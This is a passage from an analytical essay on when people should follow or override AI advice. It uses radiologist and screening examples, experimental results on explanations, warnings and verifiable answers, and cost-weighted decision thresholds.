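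A more practical worry is that the person will lose the ability to notice when the AI gets worse. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the AI's accuracy falls to 70%. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI and the radiologist are now both right in 560, only the AI in 140, only the radiologist in 190, and neither in 110. Always following the AI gives 700 correct decisions, while ignoring it would give 750. It might take months to learn the correct answers, but disagreements would rise straight away, from 270 per 1,000 scans to 330, which is too big a rise to be chance. The rise wouldn't show whether the radiologist or the AI had got worse, but it would give the hospital a reason to check.

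A radiologist who has stopped forming a first judgement would see no disagreements with the AI, so they would not notice disagreements becoming more frequent. And if years of accepting the AI's answers had reduced the radiologist's own accuracy from 75% to 65%, they would do worse relying on their own judgement again than following the AI, even though it had become less accurate.

This objection is more about how the person works than about whose answer they choose. A radiologist can record a first reading and then follow the AI whenever the two disagree. This takes extra time but doesn't reduce accuracy, and it maintains both the radiologist's skill and the record of disagreements. The hospital could save some of that time by asking for first readings on only a sample of scans, but it would then notice problems later. It would have to measure how much practice a radiologist needs to stay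 at 75%. It would also have to make sure that radiologists took the first readings seriously, which may be difficult when everyone knows that the AI's answer will prevail.

The remaining worry is Allport's, that the average may not hold for the case at hand. It didn't hold for disagreements over blurred scans, and it may not hold for other groups of scans that nobody has found yet.

Sometimes a person can't spot the AI's error but can see that the case is unlike those in the record. If all 1,000 scans came from adults and the next patient is a small child, the radiologist has no good reason to expect the AI to be right 78% of the time when they disagree. But the radiologist's own 75% accuracy was also measured on adults. The child's age is a reason to override the AI only if the radiologist's judgement is likely to hold up better than the AI's on children. If they have no idea whether it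 will, they would do better to ask a colleague who reads children's scans.

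## How well do people tell right AI advice from wrong?

In most experiments, people follow right advice somewhat more often than wrong advice, but the difference is seldom large enough to make overriding the AI worthwhile. In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and kept the AI's accuracy at 75% throughout.

The 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the correct answers beforehand. Some groups saw the AI's overall answer along with its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

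| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall answer only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Separate conclusions added | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |
| (Always following the AI) | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points from the plainest display to the richest, mostly because people followed the AI more often. With the plainest display, they followed 65% of its recommendations. Following that many at random would have made them right about 57% of the time, and their choice of which ones to follow added about 4 points. With the richest display, they followed 74%. Following that many at random would have made them right about 62% of the time, and their choices added about 5 points. Following more recommendations would therefore account for about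 4.6 of the 5.1 points.

The share of the AI's errors that participants caught fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. That drop could be due to chance, since the four groups did not differ significantly on this measure. The evidence of a drop is a little stronger for the separate conclusions considered alone. People who saw them caught 35.8% of errors, compared with 41.9% for people who did not.

By the per-decision standard, the richest display increased over-reliance from 56% of wrong advice to 65% and reduced under-reliance from 32% of right advice to 23%, so a designer who wanted people to catch errors would reject it. By the policy standard, it was an improvement, but all four groups still followed the AI too little. Under the break-even rule, overriding this AI improves overall results only if people do it more than three times as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Participants overrode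 wrong advice only about 1.4 times as often as right advice with the plainest display, and 1.6 times as often with the richest.

It would be harsh to blame them for this, because they got no feedback on their answers and so could not learn during the task how often the AI was right. The display may also have misled them. Showing the conclusions drawn from the photographs and from the specifications cut the share of errors people caught from 37.5% to 25% when the two agreed, and made no difference when they conflicted. Participants may have treated agreement as confirmation from two independent sources, but both conclusions came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

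### Warnings and second opinions

If richer displays mostly make people follow an AI more, warnings might make them follow it less. Bo and colleagues tested three ways to make 400 participants more careful with a language model's advice. One was a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. Another highlighted the words for which the model's uncertainty was highest. The third left out the final answer, so participants had to work it out from the model's reasoning.

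Each participant answered two law-school test questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. The researchers made the advice on the law questions right half the time. The table covers the law questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the model's.

| Advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
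| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

All three interventions made people less likely to accept wrong advice. But highlighting and leaving out the answer also seem to have made them less likely to accept right advice, although those drops were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two rates, and only on the law questions. This was one of twelve such comparisons, so it could easily be chance. The disclaimer also didn't significantly change how many questions people got right.

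Bo and colleagues count switching from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance. With five options per question, such switches can happen often, but they don't lower the score. A policy standard that counts only correct answers would ignore them. By that standard, participants overall still did slightly worse than if they had always followed the model. They were right 36% of the time before the advice and 46% after it, while the advice was right about half the time. Someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the model's would have reached 62%.

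People's confidence didn't reliably show whether they had judged the advice correctly, either. On the law questions, it rose more after they had followed wrong advice or rejected right advice than after they had made the right choice.

In other studies, people were much more reluctant to change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 judgements from ten data sets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When the AI disagreed with their first answers, people switched 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. They were somewhat able to tell right advice from wrong, but they rejected most of the advice that would have helped them.

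In 1,000 of these decisions, only the AI would be right in about 210 and only the person in about 130. Switching at those rates would correct 71 errors and introduce 26, a net gain of 45 over working alone. Always following the AI would give a net gain of 80. By the policy standard, people again followed the AI too little, although the AI's advantage in disagreements is much smaller than in the radiologist's 1,000 cases.

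Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, which comes from research on how people pick out faint signals from noise. It gives one number for how well someone distinguishes right advice from wrong and another for how willing they are to accept advice at all. In their data, people fell short on both.

They propose asking a second person to break the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree, without telling the second person what the AI said. This beat ordinary advice in all ten data sets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 53% of those where the AI was wrong. That 18-point gap compares with 14 points for people who saw the advice themselves, so most of the improvement seems to come from accepting the AI's answer more often. By the same calculation as before, the tie-breaker also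 gives a net gain of about 80, no better than always following the AI. It requires a second expert to look at between a fifth and a half of the cases.

### When people can check the answer

Fok and Weld think explanations usually fail because they describe how an AI reached its answer without giving people a way to verify that the answer is right. The used-car explanations fit this description, since they showed participants how the AI had interpreted a car's photographs and mileage but gave no new evidence about the car.

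Their main example of a useful explanation involves a maze. Someone has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. The AI answers yes and draws a path. Finding a path may take a long time, but checking the drawn one takes seconds. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is certainly right. People can then accept the AI's correct answers and spend their time on the mazes where the drawn path fails. This way, they can do better than either they or the AI would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than they are.

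Checking the drawn path can only confirm that the maze has a solution. If the path crosses a wall, there may still be another that doesn't, so the person has to solve the maze themselves. If the AI finds no path, it has nothing to draw for the person to check. The radiologist who missed the bleed had a similar problem. An AI that finds a bleed can mark the place for a radiologist to inspect, but an AI that finds none has no place to mark.

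A small change to the question can also make the explanation useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest. A path to one exit shows that people can reach it, but not that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. The explanation need not be complete, though, as they expect that showing 90% of a path would still save enough effort to help.

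Verifying some answers also makes the remaining ones easier to judge. In the 1,000 cases, suppose that half of the 210 right answers that contradict the radiologist come with conclusive evidence, and that none of the 60 wrong ones do. The radiologist accepts those 105. In the remaining 165 disagreements, the odds that the AI is right fall from 3.5:1 to 1.75:1. Low confidence, previously too weak a warning to act on, is now useful. If it is as common among the unverified right answers as among the verified ones, overriding the AI whenever its confidence is low would correct 30 errors and introduce 21. The radiologist would then make 909 correct decisions, compared with 888 when acting on the same warning without the evidence.

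Fok and Weld give two reasons why highlighting the words that influenced the AI seldom helps in tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The highlighted words may make a wrong answer seem plausible, such as praise for the special effects in a review that ends by calling the film terrible. Or they may be a bad reason for a right answer, which can lead people to reject it. People who don't reject it still have to work out the answer themselves. No explanation can let people verify a prediction such as whether someone will reoffend.

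Fok and Weld list 29 experiments in support of their argument. In five of them, explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. The team did not do better in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three it did, but people did just as well without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they were trying to explain results they already knew. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations before seeing how the teams performed.

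### Contradictions and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, provide newer evidence that fits the argument. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional language model called Theta answered half of the questions correctly, and its responses sometimes included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

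| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 44.5% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 52.6% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 51.5% |

Participants who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is probably because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run got right, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible. Telling right advice from wrong is especially hard when the AI makes the same mistakes people would make themselves.

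Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so they seem to have helped people tell them apart, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. People who chose to click may already have been more careful, so opening a source may not explain all of that difference.

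Some of the wrong explanations also contained contradictions. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% when it did not. They agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradiction may have removed most of the persuasive effect of adding an explanation.

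Kim and colleagues treat a contradiction as a sign that a response is unreliable. In their examples, it also lets the reader check the answer. Anyone who compares the two populations can see that Brazil has about half of the total. In another response, Theta answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. These contradictions occurred naturally, in only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations, so those three questions may have been easier. Still, 70% is a high rate of agreement with an answer that the next few lines refute.

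Quiz questions also make an AI's answer easier to check, because people may recognise a right answer that they couldn't have thought of. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI misled quiz teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. This rate isn't directly comparable with the results above, because it covers all of the teams' right answers, including those the AI may have agreed with. In the 1,000 cases, even a radiologist who always followed the AI would be misled in only 8% of the cases they had got right (60 of 750). In the quizzes, the rate rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

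An AI can also present several possible answers and leave the choice to the person. Fok and Weld describe an "evaluative" assistant as one that presents evidence for and against several options. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment on reporting illegal online content, in which people had to choose the legal provision that applied. When the AI was wrong, they chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often with an evaluative assistant than with an ordinary recommendation and explanation. This gain is large, but the overall benefit also depends on how accurately people choose when the AI is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a loss of just over 3 points in those cases would cancel out the gain.

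*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports how people's accuracy on 122 difficult questions changed when they were shown the AI's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17 points where the AI's preferred answer was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5 points, which could be chance. The wrong advice therefore did no measurable harm, although the paper also reports that people who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more often than not.

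### Using advice without accepting it

In the studies described so far, people either followed advice or rejected it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied doctors who could do something in between. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treating it must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complicated cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. A panel of five specialists had rated every treatment in advance.

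The AI had done better than the original doctors across the records of 6,928 patients, but it was much weaker on complicated cases. Always following its recommendation in the experiment would have led to the best-rated treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose a best-rated treatment 56.3% of the time.

This is less impressive than it looks, because physicians without advice scored 47.1%, already well ahead of the AI. The improvement with advice was not statistically significant. Under the policy standard, these physicians were right not to follow the AI every time. An AI's good overall record is a poor basis for a policy if people mainly consult it on the cases it handles worst.

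Participants seem to have responded differently to good and poor advice, but counting only how often they accepted it would miss this. Seeing a recommendation made them choose exactly that treatment more often (27% of the time instead of 8%), and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. The difference appeared in how often they chose a treatment one step away from the recommendation, such as the same fluids with a different decision about drugs. Good advice reduced these choices from 49% to 21%, while poor advice seems to have increased them from 26% to 39%. When the advice was poor, treatments one step away were also much more likely than more distant ones to be among the best-rated.

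The physicians therefore seem to have told good advice from poor and adjusted the poor advice. A table that records only whether advice was accepted or rejected would not capture these adjustments. Some wrote that the AI had made them reconsider the patient, and one said it "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". The evidence is thin, however, because six cases can differ in many ways besides the quality of the AI's advice.

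People can also recognise an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then checked an AI's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. If we pick one error and one correct rating at random, there is a 77% chance that the experts agreed less with the error, compared with 50% if they were guessing. Yet they rarely changed their own ratings afterwards. An experimenter who looked only at final answers would underestimate how well these experts could judge the AI, though under the policy standard this ability counts only when people use it.

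### Results across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

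Their 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, had found much the same. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses in that analysis came in decision tasks, while people and AI creating content together tended to do better than either alone. Combinations also did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

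These averages don't directly measure how well people tell right advice from wrong, because teams can also do worse than the AI by rejecting too many of its recommendations, as people did in the Berger data. The 2026 figures may also contain errors, because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The figures are more believable because they match the earlier analysis, which people did by hand on almost entirely different studies.

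Most experiments give people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. Only ten told participants in some conditions the right answers. When people had explanations but no feedback, people working with the AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When they had both explanations and feedback, they did about 0.30 better, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include no gain.

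None of these studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference. But people plausibly need to find out when an AI is wrong before they can learn to recognise its errors. If so, the experiments show how well newcomers tell right advice from wrong. A radiologist with years of confirmed diagnoses might do better, though a judge who never learns what happened to most defendants might not.

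### Do errors get harder to spot as AI improves?

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training models on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves those they don't. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research finding that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare faults. Checking an AI system could therefore become more expensive as its errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

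Direct evidence is harder to interpret. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that stronger medical models tended to have fewer detectable errors, but AI models did the detecting, so the result may not hold for doctors. The researchers have not established the cause, though length seems to be part of it, since errors in longer answers were less likely to be caught. Developers could address the effect of length without making their models less accurate.

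Better AI also makes it harder to measure how well people catch its errors. In 60 of the 1,000 cases, the radiologist starts with the right answer and the AI gives a wrong one. A hospital can use these cases to estimate how often the radiologist keeps the right answer. If the radiologist keeps it in 20 of them, the true rate is probably between 22% and 47%. With an AI that made a tenth as many errors, there would be about six such cases. If the radiologist kept the right answer in two of those, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

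The hospital could plant errors to get more cases, but its results would depend on which errors it planted. In the teaching-video study, the experts caught 29% of the AI ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

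## What changes when one kind of error costs more?

When a screening clinic recalls a healthy patient, the patient loses an afternoon and perhaps some sleep, but when it sends home someone with early cancer, that person may die. If errors differ this much in the harm they do, the most accurate policy may not have the best expected result.

Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of being ill. Recalling them does harm only if they are healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). Sending them home does harm only if they are ill, so its expected cost is *p* × C(miss). Recalling them is the better choice when its expected cost is the lower of the two, which happens when

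*p* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If the two errors are equally bad, this threshold is 50%, and the clinic should choose the more likely answer. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 20%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%.

The threshold can change whether the radiologist who saw a faint bleed, but signed the scan off because the AI found none, relied on the AI appropriately. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of such disagreements, so there is a 10% chance of a bleed. Following the AI is better if a missed bleed and a false alarm are equally bad. But if a missed bleed is more than nine times as bad, the radiologist should have overridden the AI. In that case, the radiologist over-relied under the policy standard, and would have done so even if the patient had turned out to be fine.

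### A thousand cleared patients

Suppose an AI system clears 1,000 patients in a screening programme, 20 of whom are ill, and that missing an ill patient is 100 times as bad as recalling a healthy one. If a clinician follows the AI, the 20 misses are as bad as 2,000 needless recalls. If the clinician recalls everyone, there are only 980 needless recalls. Recalling everyone is better, even though the AI is right about 98% of these patients, because a 2% chance of illness is above the threshold for recall.

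Under the per-decision standard, all 980 of those needless recalls count as under-reliance. In a yes/no task, the share of appropriate decisions equals accuracy, so the clinician who recalls everyone scores 2% and the one who follows the AI scores 98%.

Now suppose a reader looks at the same 1,000 patients and flags 300, including 18 of the 20 who are ill. Recalling only these 300 leads to 282 needless recalls and two misses, for a total cost of 482.

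| Policy | Needless recalls | Misses | Cost | Appropriate by the per-decision standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 0 | 20 | 2,000 | 980 |
| Recall everyone | 980 | 0 | 980 | 20 |
| Recall the 300 flagged patients | 282 | 2 | 482 | 716 |

The reader's overrides are wrong 94% of the time, but they result in half the cost of recalling everyone. This is because 6% of the flagged patients are ill, which is above the threshold for recall, while only 0.3% of the others are, which is below it. Recalling 300 patients at random would catch about six of the ill and cost 1,694, so the reader's ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones lowers the cost by about 1,200.

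Judged on accuracy alone, this reader isn't very good at telling ill patients from healthy ones. They flag 90% of the ill patients and 29% of the healthy ones, so a flag is only about three times as common among the ill. If both errors were equally bad, a flag would have to be more than 49 times as common among the ill to justify overriding the AI, because the odds are 49 to 1 that the AI is right. Acting on the reader's flags would then do harm, but with the same AI and the same patients it can be very valuable if missing an illness is much worse than a false alarm.

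Medical researchers make a similar comparison, called decision curve analysis, when they evaluate tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the formula:

Net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *p*ₜ is the threshold, so the last term converts false alarms into the same units as detected illnesses. With a threshold of 1/101, the net benefit is zero for following the AI, 0.0102 for recalling everyone, and 0.0152 for recalling the flagged patients. The reader therefore provides the same net benefit as a test that finds about 15 ill patients per 1,000 and raises no false alarms.

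### Weighting each verdict by its cost

A defender of the per-decision standard could weight each verdict, counting 100 for accepting a wrong all-clear and 1 for rejecting a right one. The weighted totals for the three policies are then 2,000, 980 and 482, the same as their costs, so the weighted standard ranks the policies correctly.

However, the weights have to depend on which error the person makes, not on whether they followed the AI. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of a chatbot for community health workers, treats over-reliance as the more serious problem. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That is reasonable where usual care is good. But if an AI correctly detects a cancer and the doctor overrides it, under-reliance is the error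 weighted 100.

The same decisions can have very different weighted totals depending on how borderline cases are labeled. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people judged medical images with an AI's help, and some images were borderline. When the researchers counted borderline images as healthy, they found 354 cases of over-reliance, in which people accepted 247 false alarms and 107 misses from the AI. When they counted those images as diseased, they found 533 cases, all accepted misses. If a miss is weighted 100 and a false alarm 1, the total for over-reliance is about 11,000 by the first count and 53,300 by the second.

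Even with the right weights, a sound precaution still counts as a mistake under this standard. A flagged patient has a 6% chance of being ill, so the expected loss is 6 from sending them home and 0.94 from recalling them. But 94 out of 100 such patients turn out to be healthy, and for each of them the recall counts as a small error, while sending them home would have counted as correct.

This matters if people learn from their grades. If a supervisor reviewed each case afterwards and told the reader they had been wrong 282 times and right 18 times, the reader might well start recalling fewer patients. Needless recalls are still a real harm, and a reader who could find the same 18 patients with only 100 flags would spare 200 people from one. That is a reason to help the reader better distinguish patients who need recalling from those who don't, but it doesn't show that any of the 282 recalls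 was unjustified given what the reader could see.

Grading acceptance and rejection also leaves out cheaper precautions that neither simply follow the AI nor override it. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wrong AI diagnosis may still prompt a clinician to run a test or schedule an early follow-up, which could help the patient. Suppose a blood test costs a tenth as much as a recall and would reliably pick out the two ill patients whom the reader didn't flag. Testing the 700 unflagged patients would cost 70 and avoid 200 in misses, cutting the total from 482 to 352.

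### Treating "yes" and "no" differently

Engineers compared the consequences of misses and false alarms long before AI systems advised radiologists. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) describes a way to decide whether a person or an automated system should watch for failures. The method requires each one's rates of misses and false alarms, how common failures are, and the losses from wrong decisions and benefits of right ones.

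Suppose there are 10 failures in every 1,000 checks. An automated monitor misses 10% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other 990 checks, while a person misses 5% and raises a false alarm in 10%. The person makes nearly five times as many errors. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the monitor is the better choice, because its errors do as much harm as about 120 false alarms, compared with 149 for the person. If a miss does 200 times as much harm, the person is better, with a total of 199 compared with about 220 for the monitor.

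That comparison gives the whole job to one or the other. A person with an AI adviser can instead require different amounts of evidence to reject each of its two answers. Suppose the screening AI also marks 100 patients as ill and is right about 30 of them. Their chance of illness is far above 1%, so the clinician should recall them unless there is very strong evidence that they are healthy. To justify sending one of them home, a reassuring sign would have to be about 43 times as common among the healthy patients in this group as among the ill ones. For a patient whom the AI has cleared, the sign would need to be only about twice as common among the healthy as among the ill. The clinician should therefore accept "yes" much more readily than "no", even though the AI is right 98% of the time when it answers "no" and 30% of the time when it answers "yes".

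An AI adviser can also account for the difference in severity between errors when choosing what to recommend. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes a system for a setting in which a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. The system's design assumes that experts are therefore reluctant to drop a diagnosis and more willing to add one. The resulting adviser almost always recommends changing "no disease" to "disease" rather than the reverse.

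Breast screening programmes already treat the AI's two answers differently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women. The AI marked scans as normal, or raised a "safety net" alert for suspicious ones, only when its confidence was high. It made no prediction about the rest. According to *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, a review that summarises the results, radiologists with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the comparison group, and recalled fewer women. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much of the gain came from treating the two answers differently.

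Always acting on a "yes" can greatly increase the number of women recalled for more tests. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, which combined the results of many studies, covered programmes in which an AI replaced one of two human readers. On average, cancer detection stayed about the same, but the change in recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The outlying results came from studies in which a positive answer from either reader was enough to recall a woman. When programmes instead used AI to sort patients by risk, recalls fell by 11% and detection again stayed about the same.

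To apply the threshold, people also need to know how common the disease is. Giving this too little weight is called *base rate neglect*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result do. Someone who thinks the figure is 80% is badly wrong, but if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, following up the result is right whether the figure is 7% or 80%.

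Their experiment tested what happens when an AI gives one answer too often. The 46 participants read lists of symptoms and decided whether each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The researchers had trained one AI on equal numbers of cases of each disease and another on data in which about 90% of the patients had dengue, so the second AI diagnosed dengue far too often. Each AI was right in half of the cases participants saw.

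| | Balanced AI | Dengue-heavy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer (RAIR) | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own right answer (RSR) | 58% | 75% |
| Gave up their own right answer | 42% | 25% |

von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the dengue-heavy AI's bias and stopped relying on it. The last row makes this less convincing as a sign of good judgement. With the balanced AI, participants switched more often when its advice was right than when it was wrong. With the dengue-heavy AI, they did so about half as often when it was right. Its advice also increased the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold by more than half, while the balanced AI's advice reduced them by about a fifth. Over time, people who used the dengue-heavy AI even began to choose dengue more often before they saw its advice.

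The low RAIR may not be a failure, though. The researchers told participants that dengue is very rare in Europe, but they drew the patients from a data set with equal numbers of each disease. Participants who believed that dengue was rare had good reason to doubt almost every diagnosis of it. The per-decision standard counted those doubts as under-reliance whenever the invented patient did have dengue.

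A suitable policy for such an AI is to treat "dengue" as weak evidence and "cold" as strong evidence. The imbalance isn't necessarily a flaw. Developers may deliberately make a system quick to suspect a dangerous disease, but then its users need to know. If the developers have already set the AI to clear only patients with less than a 1% chance of illness, a clinician who recalls some of those patients as a precaution is counting the harm of a missed case twice.

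### Which total should count?

Some policies have good average results but occasionally fail badly. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes a study of this problem by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Participants looked at the records of 10 intensive-care patients and rated how concerned they were about each. In some conditions they saw an AI's prediction of an emergency, notes on the relevant data, or both.

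*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Participants working without AI easily handled some of the cases that it got wrong.

Suppose an AI gave its best predictions for 95 of 100 patients and its worst for the other five. If we take the midpoint of each range, nurses would do about 52% better on average. A hospital that looked only at the average would not find out that its nurses had become worse than useless at judging five of the patients. The participants were mostly undergraduates rating records, so experienced nurses at a bedside might cope better. Still, the researchers make a good case for testing people and AI together, and for reporting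 their results separately for when the AI performs well, moderately and badly.

A policy standard that uses expected costs can account for rare disasters by giving them a high enough cost. That works only if someone knows roughly how often they happen, which a test with deliberately chosen cases can't show. People can also disagree about whether the expected cost is the right total. Suppose one policy costs a hospital 500 every year. Another costs 300 in most years but 3,000 in one year out of 20, when a fault in the AI goes unnoticed. The second has the lower expected cost, at 435 a year, but a hospital might still prefer the first because it could not cope with a year that cost 3,000. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. A hospital that chose the steadier policy would still be applying the policy standard, but with a different view of what makes a result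 best.

Totals can also hide which people the errors affect. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. An AI advised them on 14 biographies and got six wrong, all following stereotypes. It labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw highlighted words that had supposedly influenced it, either words relevant to the job or words associated with gender.

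Accuracy was between 57% and 59% in all three groups, with no significant difference, and the highlighting didn't make people better at choosing which recommendations to override. But it changed how the errors were split between women and men. Without highlighting, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers and 22% of the men. This gap of about 19 percentage points fell to 10 in the group that saw the gendered words highlighted, because participants mistook fewer women and more men for teachers. The gap grew in the group that saw the job-related words highlighted.

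Someone who counts only correct decisions has no reason to prefer any of the three displays, but an employer that uses such labels to decide who sees a job advertisement does, because one group of professors would miss the advertisement twice as often as another. Giving one kind of error more weight doesn't solve this if every missed professor counts the same. The employer would also have to give weight to the gap between groups or set a limit on it.

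Displays that draw attention to bias might help with this, though the evidence is hard to interpret. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, or with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. People showed less sex and ethnic bias with the charts than when deciding alone, but only marginally less than with recommendations alone. The bias figures were random, so participants can't have been correcting a real bias in the AI. The charts may simply have reminded them to be fair.

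### Who sets the costs?

Many people can say how high the risk of cancer would have to be before they wanted a biopsy, but few can say how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* uses the first answer to work out the second. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below, treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* uses the same method to calculate that someone with a threshold of 5% regards an untreated disease as 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

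These answers are preferences, and measuring an AI's accuracy more carefully won't reveal them. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes that the gains and losses are unknown in most medical applications. Researchers therefore usually calculate net benefit across a range of thresholds. The table does something similar for the 1,000 cleared patients.

| A miss costs as much as | Follow the AI | Recall the flagged patients | Recall everyone |
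|---|---|---|---|
| 10 needless recalls | 200 | 302 | 980 |
| 30 needless recalls | 600 | 342 | 980 |
| 100 needless recalls | 2,000 | 482 | 980 |
| 500 needless recalls | 10,000 | 1,282 | 980 |

Without the reader, the best policy changes from following the AI to recalling everyone once a miss is judged 49 times as bad as a needless recall. Two people who put the figure at 30 and 100 would therefore choose different policies. With the reader, recalling the flagged patients is best for any figure from about 16 to 349, so both would choose it. Better discrimination can thus sometimes let people agree on a policy while they still weigh the errors differently.

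Developers often choose the threshold. *Preparing for the bedside* describes a model that predicts postpartum depression in one health system. Its developers set the threshold below 50% to catch more women at risk, assuming that follow-up would do little harm and that its cost would be tolerable. They may be right, but a woman who dislikes being questioned about her mental health, or a clinic without enough staff to do it, might disagree.

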